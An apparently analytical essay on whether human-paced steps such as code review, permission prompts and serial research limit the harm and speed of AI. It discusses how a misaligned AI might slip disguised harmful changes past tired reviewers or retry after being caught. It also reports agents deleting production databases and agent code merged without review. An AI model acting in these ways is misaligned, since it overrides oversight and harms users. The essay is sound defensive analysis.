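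In some systems, one harmful item can cause damage equal to the value of the whole system. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* lists computer security, electrical grids and oil pipelines as cases where the failure of one component may disable an entire network. Approving fewer changes a week makes such a failure less frequent but no less severe. One harmful item can also open a way around the bottleneck, as when a reviewer approves a small change that gives an AI agent the passwords to live servers. The damage may also grow until someone notices it.

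### Which condition matters for which hybrid

The main danger from a misaligned AI working among honest people is that it will bypass the bottleneck, because an AI that is trying to do harm has reason to look for ways around it that it would otherwise find only by accident. The next danger is a lapse in reviewers' vigilance. Such an AI could send harmful changes when reviewers are tired, or make them resemble changes that reviewers usually approve. A catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes would then overstate how often reviewers catch deliberate harm.

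A criminal who reviews an AI's attack programs removes only the ones that do not work, so careful review does not protect victims. If ten working programs a week each do $50,000 of damage, the total is $500,000, the same as the software team's worst case. The criminal can also stop checking. If the AI writes 1,000 programs a week and half of them would work without review, sending them all releases 500 working attacks instead of ten. A limit on damage per attack is therefore more useful against criminals than a limit based on how fast they read.

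In an organisation with harmful incentives, a reviewer needs a reason to refuse as well as the ability to see what is wrong. The American health insurer Cigna is a disputed example. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's software flagged claims whose diagnosis did not match the treatment, and its doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. Company documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that speed, one doctor could sign 120,000 denials in a 40-hour week. Many states required a doctor's review, but signing this quickly does almost nothing to limit R.

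Cigna rejects this account. It says the process simply matches codes, without AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It also says that the review happens after treatment, that 94% of the claims are paid automatically, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they used the system to reject claims quickly. The company also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from what they approve.

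### Building and breaking

Even where a check works well, it may slow useful work more than harm, because a useful product needs all its essential parts to work, while an attack may need only one success. In Liang's example, an AI that was 99% reliable at each step had only a 36.6% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. By the same calculation, an attacker whose tries each have a 1% chance of success has a 63.4% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

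An AI that fails one step in a hundred is poorly suited to building long projects unless people check its work for errors. An AI that fails ninety-nine times in a hundred may still be a dangerous attacker, because it can often discard its failures, especially when each attempt takes few resources and success is obvious.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a related distinction in 1983 between two kinds of public good, meaning a benefit that everyone in a group shares. On an island where each resident builds part of the dike, the lowest part determines how well the whole island is protected. This is a weakest-link good. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes it as

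X = min x_i

where x_i is the contribution of resident i and X is the protection that everyone receives. For a best-shot good, the largest contribution determines the result, so X = max x_i. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of a city with several walls, where only the highest one matters.

Varian applies the distinction to computer systems, whose reliability may depend on the least careful programmer or administrator. In the weakest-link case, a system becomes less reliable as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom being careful takes great effort. Stopping every attack is a weakest-link task. Carrying out one successful attack is a best-shot task, with many attempts in place of many contributors.

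*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. When there are many fronts, the defender gains nothing from the contest even with an advantage on each, and sometimes gives up without a fight. *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) quotes the Irish Republican Army's statement, "We only have to be lucky once", made after its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton.

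However, the attacker does not always win. Arce and colleagues find that a terrorist group in their model may choose not to attack at all. In Varian's model, where the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, the result depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain. If this relative cost is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to make the maximum effort. AI could move a contest from the first case to the second by lowering the cost of attacks, and a human-paced step that the attacker cannot skip would work against this.

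### When tries are not independent

The 63% figure assumes that the result of one try does not affect the next, and that no shared cause makes them all succeed or fail together. If an attacker sends the same program to 100 computers with identical software, either all of them have the flaw or none do. If the chance that they have it is 1%, the attacker's chance of success is 1% whether the program goes to one computer or all 100. An attacker who knows that exactly one of 100 possible passwords works, and who never repeats a guess, is certain to succeed by the hundredth try.

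| Number of tries | Identical tries | Independent tries | Search without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |

Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. Suppose a misaligned AI submits harmful changes to a reviewer who catches 99% of them. If the team treats each change it catches as an ordinary bug and carries on, the AI has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 100 attempts. If the team shuts the AI down the first time it catches one, the chance is only 1%, since the first attempt ends in either success or shutdown. If the team waits for three catches, the chance is about 3%.

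A slow check gives people time to react. At ten changes a week, 100 attempts take ten weeks. If the AI could make them all at once, they could be over before anyone had investigated the first. But the benefit depends on reviewers recognising a failed attempt as an attack. If a reviewer treats it as a coding error and sends it back with a note, the AI can try again, and the note may help it improve the next attempt.

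Shared weaknesses among reviewers can also make review less effective. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful changes would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent. If both were trained in the same way and overlook the same faults, together they still miss close to 20%.

### Harms that are long chains

The best reply to the asymmetry is that many harms also require every step to work. A fraudster has to find a victim, win their trust, persuade them to pay, receive the money through an account that the bank doesn't freeze, and move it on before anyone can recover it. If a fraud has ten necessary steps and each works 80% of the time, the fraud succeeds only 10.7% of the time. An AI that made one step certain to work would raise this to just 13.4%. Even if nine steps were certain to work, the fraud would succeed only 80% of the time.

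Amdahl's law also applies to this kind of fraud, so the hours of work that only people can do limit how many frauds one gang can complete in a week.

Weapons that could kill very large numbers of people require a longer chain of steps. Arce and colleagues noted in 2012 that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had not proved cost-efficient for terrorists compared with conventional or suicide attacks. They were hard to obtain and weaponize, and intelligence services were more likely to detect them. Better AI advice could help with some of these steps, but it would not supply the materials or prevent detection. The brake applies fully to these harms as long as the slow steps remain necessary.

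A chain limits each attempt, but there may be many attempts. If each gang has a 10.7% chance of completing the ten-step fraud and ten gangs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 68%. If an attempt takes six months of human work, one gang needs five years to make ten attempts, but ten gangs working in parallel need only six months. For fraud, the human-paced steps still keep total damage in proportion to the number of people involved. For a weapon that could cause a catastrophe the first time it works, the number of groups able to try matters more than how many attempts each group can make.

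## Software development: what human code review holds back

Frauds and attacks leave few records of how long each step took, but software teams record who did almost every step of their work and when. Researchers can therefore trace the extra output from AI as it moves from the programmer towards the user, and see where it stops.

Programmers save their work in commits, small sets of related changes that the team can later undo. They usually work on a branch, a separate copy of the code, so that unfinished work does not disturb anyone else. When the work is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, a request for colleagues to read the changes. A reviewer may comment, ask for revisions or approve. Someone then merges the changes into the main branch, the team's shared version. From time to time, the team packages that version as a numbered release for users.

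Some projects skip parts of this path. A lone developer may merge a pull request that nobody else has read, and a company that runs a website may deploy merged code within minutes, without a numbered release.

### On GitHub, 180% more commits and 30% more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of AI's extra output remains after each stage of software development. They followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. They used records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to help identify when each developer first used an AI tool. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone.

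Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look better than it is. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been about equally active on the adoption date and over the 12 weeks before it. They drew the matches from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI do use it privately. Before adoption, the two groups followed similar trends. They also ran the same comparison for coding tools without AI and checked their autocomplete estimate against an earlier field experiment.

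Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding independent agents brought it to 180%. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations of tools at each level.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
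| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues fitted these results to a version of the weak-link formula in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new human effort. The pattern is consistent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect AI to ease these bottlenecks as it improves.

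However, these figures reflect more than review. The largest drop, from 17.3 to 3.9, comes between lines of code and files changed, usually before anyone but the author has seen the work. The later drop from 2.5 to 1.3 reflects review, but also testing, decisions about what to ship, and projects that never publish a release. A blog post that shares the paper's title, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), argues against treating software as a production line because one commit routinely changes fifty files. It still describes the hierarchy as useful for locating where human approval and coordination slow things down.

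The number of releases may also be a poor measure of harm. If pull requests rise to 2.5 times their old number and releases to only 1.3 times, an average release could contain about 1.9 times as many pull requests as before. A harmful change can do the same damage whether it ships alone or with others. If teams merged and shipped the same share of pull requests as before, and the harmful share stayed the same, the number of harmful changes reaching users would rise by 150%. The real increase is probably smaller, because some of the extra pull requests belong to projects that nobody releases.

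Low use may also limit the harm from faulty new applications. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications on the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 on all but SourceForge, where it has changed little, but total use in the first three months after launch has not risen on any of the four. A growing share of new applications fail to reach even a modest audience. Either many of them are poor or people take time to discover them, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, a faulty application with no users harms nobody, but this offers no protection when an AI changes software that millions of people already use.

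The study is also limited because it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and leaves out most software that companies write for business customers or their own staff. Despite careful matching, adopters may have had plans that their past activity did not reveal. Demirer and colleagues also cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI agents reduced experienced developers' productivity by 19%, while other studies found gains of 35% to 40%. The size of the coding gain is therefore less certain than the finding that it shrinks between coding and release.

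### Longer queues at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examine the company software missing from the GitHub study. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. Jellyfish combines GitHub records with calendars and Jira, a program in which teams list tasks, or "issues", and mark them resolved. In this study, a resolved issue means that the finished code has gone into service, so resolved issues measure what reaches users more closely than commits or pull requests do.

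The version of 14 November 2026 covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026) gives the same figures. The version draws on 445 million recorded events between January 2021 and August 2026, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

Because firms adopted AI agents at different times, Chen and Stratton can compare how a firm changed after adoption with changes over the same period in firms that adopted later or not at all. The comparison is fair if all the firms would have followed similar paths without adoption. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the adoption date depends on how long a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and small trials, which need not be related to how fast the firm is growing.

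Their estimates have moved between versions, as the table shows.

| Change after a firm adopts coding agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time from submission to approval | longer | +56.1% |

The November estimate for resolved issues is above the top of the August version's plausible range. Jellyfish reported that a still earlier version, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, found no significant increase in features shipped. The later data include five more months of agent use and a different set of firms. Better agents, more practice or the change of sample could each explain the rise, so the 13.7% figure reflects one point in time and may already be too low.

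Resolved issues rose much less than pull requests, and the delays suggest that review is the cause. Woodruff reports that a change waits 59.9% longer for a reviewer to pick it up, and that active review then takes 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose 38.6%. According to the August version, a larger share of changes also needed revision.

With 35.7% more pull requests and a 56.1% longer wait, the average number awaiting approval should roughly double (1.357 × 1.561 ≈ 2.1), because in a stable queue the average number of items waiting equals the number that arrive per week times the average wait in weeks. But a longer queue does not by itself reduce the number of changes that get through. If the queue has stopped growing, as many changes leave it each week as enter it, and output falls short only because reviewers reject some changes or because each finished task now takes more pull requests.

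Woodruff attributes the gap between pull requests and finished work to reviewers catching faults and sending the code back. The rise in comments and revisions supports this, although repeatedly revising clumsy but harmless code would also widen the gap.

Chen and Stratton estimate that firms cut coding labour by 22.7% and increased review labour by 43.4%. Since lines of code rose 44%, each line received about as much review labour as before. Reviewers therefore seem to have remained as attentive as before, with more people sharing the work, while changes spent longer in the queue. These estimates suggest a more modest response than Woodruff's conclusion that the typical firm began reviewing code more closely.

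This is still better than rushing like the software team's reviewer, who halved the time spent on each change and caught fewer of the harmful ones. The bottleneck is also hard to widen. People who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, so a firm's new reviewers first need time to learn how its software works.

### Bugs, outages and sabotage

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimated change was slightly negative. If bug reports stayed level while pull requests rose 35.7%, reported bugs per pull request fell by about 26%. In the damage formula, the product of the harmful share m and the miss rate 1 − d would have fallen by the same proportion. If the harmful share stayed constant and reviewers had been missing 20% of faults, they would now miss just under 15%. If AI code arrives with more faults, as Chen and Stratton's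 model implies, reviewers would have to be catching an even larger share.

This is the best available support for the weak version of the claim. Firms produced far more code, people still reviewed it, and users did not report more faults.

Human review may not be the only reason the bug count stayed steady. Most of the firms (79.1%) had adopted AI review tools, though people still did most of the reviewing. Better testing could also have helped. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found small but consistent improvements in testing among developers whose projects had adopted agents. If tests and AI tools stopped the extra bugs, the steady count is weak evidence that the pace of human review limits harm.

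Earlier figures are less reassuring. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools* cites a June 2025 analysis by the software company Faros AI, which covered more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while their review time rose 91% and bugs rose 9%. This comparison is weaker than Chen and Stratton's because teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in many ways. Even so, bugs rose far less than the number of merged pull requests.

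Bug counts are a poor guide to serious damage because they give a misplaced button the same weight as a failure that takes a hospital's records offline. Woodruff notes that the study has no data on incidents such as outages, and that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than average. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-written commits. The engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve any AI-generated code. This interview shows that serious failures can occur in a firm with review, but not how common they are.

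Users may not report a security hole, because the software appears to work. Slides from Essence of Software, a site about software design, describe a case from February 2026 at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The code that ran in every visitor's browser contained a key to Moltbook's database. This exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to a service, but a user who could read and write posts normally would have seen no bug to report.

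Sabotage is even harder to measure this way. *The End of Code Review* (2026) lists four purposes that software engineers have long given for review: finding defects, enforcing a consistent style, spreading knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. Catching a colleague who is trying to deceive the reviewer is not among them. A reviewer who finds an odd line normally asks what the author meant and accepts a sensible answer. This works well when an honest author has made a mistake, but an AI that planted the line deliberately could give an equally sensible answer.

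The steady bug count is therefore decent evidence about an honest AI's mistakes but almost none about a misaligned AI. To learn how reviewers handle deception, a company would have to plant disguised harmful changes among ordinary ones and count how many its reviewers caught.

### Two forecasts for 2031

Chen and Stratton also use their model to simulate the next five years. If review keeps its present pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%, or about 35% a year.

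The first scenario follows the pattern Amdahl's law predicts, but the limit it places on harm is fairly loose. If reviewed changes grew in proportion to output, and the harmful share, the catch rate and the damage per missed change stayed the same, total damage would also rise 57.8%.

In the fast scenario, damage would reach 4.4 times its present level unless reviewers became more accurate as well as faster. If a team's reviewers now miss 20% of harmful changes, they could miss no more than 12.7% in the slow scenario and 4.5% in the fast one to keep damage at today's level. The simulation does not show that fast review must be careless. Better tests and smaller changes could help people understand code more quickly, and AI reviewers might catch faults that people miss.

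But the difference between the two forecasts gives firms a strong reason to speed up review any way they can. Woodruff points out that a firm can actually make review faster, or it can approve more changes automatically and set targets for how quickly people merge them. Both reduce the time to approval, so a manager who watches only that number can't tell which one happened. Some firms already press their engineers for speed, such as the enterprise with a "2x mandate" in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026).

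*The End of Code Review* goes further, arguing that mandatory human review creates the appearance of assurance while turning reviewers into the next bottleneck, and that teams should replace it with AI checks. If human review gives only the appearance of assurance, removing it would lose little safety. The steady bug counts at Chen and Stratton's firms are some evidence that it still provides real assurance.

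### Where people check less

Other data show reviewers becoming less thorough. Awan followed 669 developers across 103 code repositories before and after AI agents began to contribute. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in how people develop software. Coding effort held steady, and developers' pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer.

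Developers in Awan's comparison repositories may have used AI on their own computers without leaving a trace. Demirer and colleagues matched adopters with developers from a year earlier because so many apparent non-users had taken up AI privately. If developers in Awan's comparison group did the same, AI might explain part of the decline in both groups. A hasty reviewer is more likely to miss a harmful change, whatever the reason for the haste.

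Awan's results and Chen and Stratton's can both be right. A company that pays to monitor its engineers can assign more of them to review, while a project that depends on volunteers may have nobody to assign. The brake would then be strongest in well-run firms, and measurements there would overstate its strength elsewhere.

Some changes by AI agents are merged with no recorded human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 pull requests by AI agents that were merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. The repositories all belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Of the 230 pull requests, 44.3% had no recorded human reviewer. Among the agents, the share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, and the median time to merge ranged from 11 minutes for OpenAI Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor.

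The sample is small, especially for each agent, and a developer who reads an agent's work before merging it may not be recorded as a reviewer. But if the changes without a recorded reviewer went unread, reviewers who catch 80% of the harmful changes they read would catch only about 45% of all harmful changes.

Coding agents can also ask for permission while they work, for example before they edit a file or run a command. These human checks can come hundreds of times in a session, whereas code review happens once per pull request. Spending 20 seconds on each of 300 requests would take 100 minutes. At two seconds each, they would take ten minutes, but the user would have little chance of understanding a complicated command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that many users faced with this choice had let the agent act without asking.

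A high approval rate does not show that users are careless. If 99 in 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 99% of requests, which is almost impossible to distinguish in a short record from the 100% of someone who approves everything without reading. The share of harmful requests that users refuse is a more useful measure. *Habituation at the Gate* found that approvals rose in reviews of agents' code and that reviewers examined the code less. The decline in scrutiny is more worrying, because better code could also explain the rise in approvals.

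### Deletions that no reviewer saw

An agent with direct access to a live system can do damage without a pull request. In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was experimenting with "vibe coding", in which a person describes what they want and an AI writes the software. The slides from Essence of Software record that the AI agent of Replit, the coding platform the founder was using, deleted the production database, which is the one a live service depends on.

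PocketOS, the car rental software company, lost its data in a similar way nine months later. Both teams would have lost their data just as quickly if they had taken a week to approve each pull request, and neither loss required an AI with a harmful aim.

A team can bring these actions back under human control by giving an agent a key that can read data but not delete it, or by setting the database to block any deletion until a person confirms it. Confirmation would barely delay ordinary work, because teams rarely need to delete a whole database. Someone asked to confirm this once a year also has more reason to read the request than someone who answers hundreds a day.

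The large studies of software output provide little evidence of how often agents cause this kind of loss. Demirer and colleagues counted code, pull requests, releases and app use, while Chen and Stratton had bug reports but no record of incidents. A company whose agent erased its customers' records could still appear in either data set to review code carefully.

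## Scientific research: which steps can be done in parallel

An AI agent can delete a database with one command, but other kinds of damage require discoveries that nobody has made yet. Liang argues that a misaligned AI could not quickly develop new capabilities, because discovery is serial work. This is reassuring only to the extent that the delays in research are unavoidable. Some steps take as long as cells need to grow. Others take months because paperwork is awaiting approval, and enough money or AI could remove most of that delay.

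### Biomedical research

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the result. It classes eight as cognitive and one, carrying out the experiment, as physical. It also collects 20 figures from 16 publications on how much AI and automation have sped up such work.

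The speedups fell into two clusters. Many were below 3 times, and most of the rest were above 10 times for physical tasks or above 50 times for cognitive ones. Hebenstreit and colleagues took a speedup of 2 times from the lower cluster as realistic for AI at the time. They chose 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical tasks, both from the upper cluster, as ceilings for a much more capable future AI.

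The evidence for the ceilings is uneven. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, a job that human editors say takes 10 to 40 hours. Other reports in the review come from a company's internal data and from a PhD student who said a robotic laboratory had repeated years of work in a week. Nobody has measured a whole biomedical project running at close to these speeds.

Some of the physical speedups also increase throughput more than they reduce latency. One automated chemistry laboratory handled 16 samples at a time and finished 688 experiments in 8 days. A chemist taking half a day per experiment would have needed 344 days, so the laboratory was about 43 times as fast. But if every batch was full, the laboratory ran 43 batches, or 5.4 a day, compared with the chemist's two experiments a day. If each experiment had depended on the result of the last, the laboratory would therefore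 have been only 2.7 times as fast.

To estimate the effect on a whole project, Hebenstreit and colleagues use a version of Amdahl's law with a fixed delay added:

Total time = (compressible time ÷ speedup) + non-compressible time

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work. Three of the physical months are waits that no technology can shorten, such as the time a tumour takes to grow. The table shows how many months the project takes at different speeds.

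| | Physical work at the old pace | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at the old pace | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Even with both ceilings reached, the project is only ten times as fast. The biological wait's share of the total time has grown from 8% to 83%, and an infinitely fast AI could save only another 0.6 months.

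The example also assumes that AI speeds up ethics approval and publication a hundredfold, along with the other cognitive tasks. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average times of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval. Journals take 199 days on average to publish a paper after researchers post it as a preprint (a version shared online before peer review). If AI shortened neither step, 50 days for approval and 199 days for publication would add about 8.2 months. The project would then take 11.7 months, about three times as fast as before instead of ten times.

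These institutional delays are a poor basis for a lasting brake. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a paper in each round. Nearly all of that time was waiting, so a journal could shorten it greatly without asking reviewers to read faster. Waits for biological processes are much harder to remove, though better computer simulations might replace some experiments.

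Hebenstreit and colleagues list other limits, including the cost of automated laboratories, missing data (scientists seldom publish failed experiments), and decisions that still need human oversight. They also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which had taken 72 months on average. Seven of the eight thought the ceiling for carrying out experiments was too high, and all seven who answered said the same about designing them. Four of the eight found the ceiling for preparing manuscripts plausible. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

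Eight people are too few to establish any of these numbers, and they were judging AI that did not yet exist. Their doubts about experiments still deserve some weight, because they knew which steps had taken months. One pointed out that a study of how patients are doing three months after a treatment takes at least three months.

### Covid-19 vaccines and the price of overlap

The Covid-19 vaccine programmes are a well-known case of people shortening a chain of serial steps without relying on AI. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, a trial of about 30,000 people began on 27 July, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine on 18 December. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, often cited as the previous record, took about four years to develop.

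A vaccine company normally finishes one trial before starting the next, and waits for good results before paying for large-scale production, because most candidates fail and the later steps cost more. In 2020, governments took on much of the financial risk. The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, paid for manufacturing while trials were still under way, and companies began large trials while still following volunteers from the small ones. Some of this spending was bound to be wasted. Australia had ordered 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine, and cancelled the order in December 2020 after the vaccine caused false positive results on HIV tests.

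So some steps had been serial only because overlapping them was too risky for a company spending its own money. Others could not be overlapped or shortened. Moderna's volunteers had to wait 28 days between doses, and the FDA wanted a median of at least two months of follow-up after the second dose to look for side effects. Together, these waits take about three months, no matter how many people join the trial.

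Another wait did depend on the number of volunteers, because Moderna's researchers planned to count 151 cases of Covid-19 before making their main comparison between vaccine and placebo. Twice as many volunteers would produce those cases in roughly half the time, so money could shorten this step by paying for more volunteers in parallel. The eleven months also leave out years of earlier serial work, in which scientists studied related coronaviruses and learned how to make vaccines from messenger RNA, the genetic material in Moderna's vaccine.

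The FDA still saw the trial results before the public got the vaccine, so overlapping the steps risked money but kept the human check in place. A developer with no regulator could overlap the same steps and also start using the product before the tests were finished.

### How many AI researchers can work at once

AI research doesn't have to wait for biological processes such as tumour growth, and once an AI can do the research, a company can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models overstate the benefit of running more copies. A firm that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as much of the same product, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge.

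Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line could let them test many ideas at once, but someone has to build the simulator first.

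One constraint on AI research is serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so adding chips allows more runs at once but doesn't shorten any single run. Faster chips would shorten each run. A company also couldn't avoid the chain by testing every possible model at once, because there are too many. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that make it up, could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

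The second constraint is coordination. A million AI researchers help only if they avoid repeating each other's work, learn from one another's results and combine their work. They have an advantage here because new copies can start with all the knowledge of existing ones. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

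"Parallelization technology" is the term for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. The factory's simulator is one example, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology needed to use it in parallel. Suppose that AI then automates research, and that better AI supplies ever more research effort. There are three cases:

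- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, it never becomes the limit, and the usual predictions of explosive progress are unaffected.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

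Nobody knows which case is real. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently, and the same fixed period to work on it. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The fixed period matters because progress in a long project also slows as the easy improvements run out, which would look like a coordination problem.

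Trammell concludes only that forecasts have left out these limits, which might delay an explosion. Automation could also speed up research without adding researchers, for example by making each one more intelligent.

### The parallelization exponent

A simpler way to model crowding is to assume that multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies the speed of research by N^λ, where λ (lambda) is the parallelization exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed. If λ is below 1, some of their work overlaps, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.4, having 50 times as many researchers makes research about 4.8 times as fast (50^0.4).

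| Exponent | Speed with 50 times the workers | Workers needed for 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 times | about 2,150 times as many |
| 0.4 | 4.8 times | about 320 times as many |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | about 27 times as many |
| 1 | 50 times | 10 times as many |

Small differences in the exponent therefore matter a lot. But the exponent applies only to the number of workers. If the same researchers each thought 50 times faster, they would not crowd each other any more than before, and work that consisted only of thinking would go 50 times as fast. AI could increase both the number of workers and their speed.

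The exponent is also reasonable for a team that grows tenfold, but it overstates the speedup for one that grows a millionfold. Suppose the engineers at Trammell's factory now need a year to double its productivity. To do it in ten minutes, they would have to work about 53,000 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.4, the formula implies that a team about 630 billion times as large could manage this, whereas Trammell's point is that no team could.

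### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, relies on very large speedups. Its forecasters first estimated how long people would take to reach a series of milestones without AI help. The median estimate was 19 years from an AI that matches the best human AI researcher to one that is vastly better, and another 95 years from there to an AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. They then divided these times by how much AI would speed up the work, starting at 25 times when AI matches the best researcher and reaching 250 times when it is vastly better. At a constant 250-fold speedup, 95 years of work takes about four and a half months.

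A blog post, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, objects that such speedups require AI to accelerate almost every detail of the work. Besides designing and running experiments, people building a better model collect and clean data, write evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others. The arithmetic supports the objection. For a 25-fold speedup, at most 80 hours of a 2,000-hour working year can remain at the old pace. The limit falls to 8 hours for a 250-fold speedup and to 1 hour for a 2,000-fold speedup, the highest figure in the forecast.

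The forecasters had anticipated this. Even if experiments take half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed them up, an AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. The critic replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but AI development has many parts, and being excellent at one does not always make up for being slow at another.

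The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a better reply, pointing out that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant ability. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to match or beat people at whatever task would otherwise become the bottleneck, so by the time one exists, no slow human step remains. The critic accepted this in a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone.

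One remaining doubt is that a milestone that includes the hardest tasks will take longer to reach than one that leaves them out, especially where the tasks are messy and success is hard to verify. Another is the critic's question of whether AI could deliver such speedups with roughly the same supply of chips, real-world data and human experts. The original objection also holds until a milestone is reached, while people still do some of the steps.

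*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes three imaginary companies that use the same total chip time, measured in years of work by one H100, a powerful AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a leading AI company | a normal mix | like the world's 100 best |
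| Chip time (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

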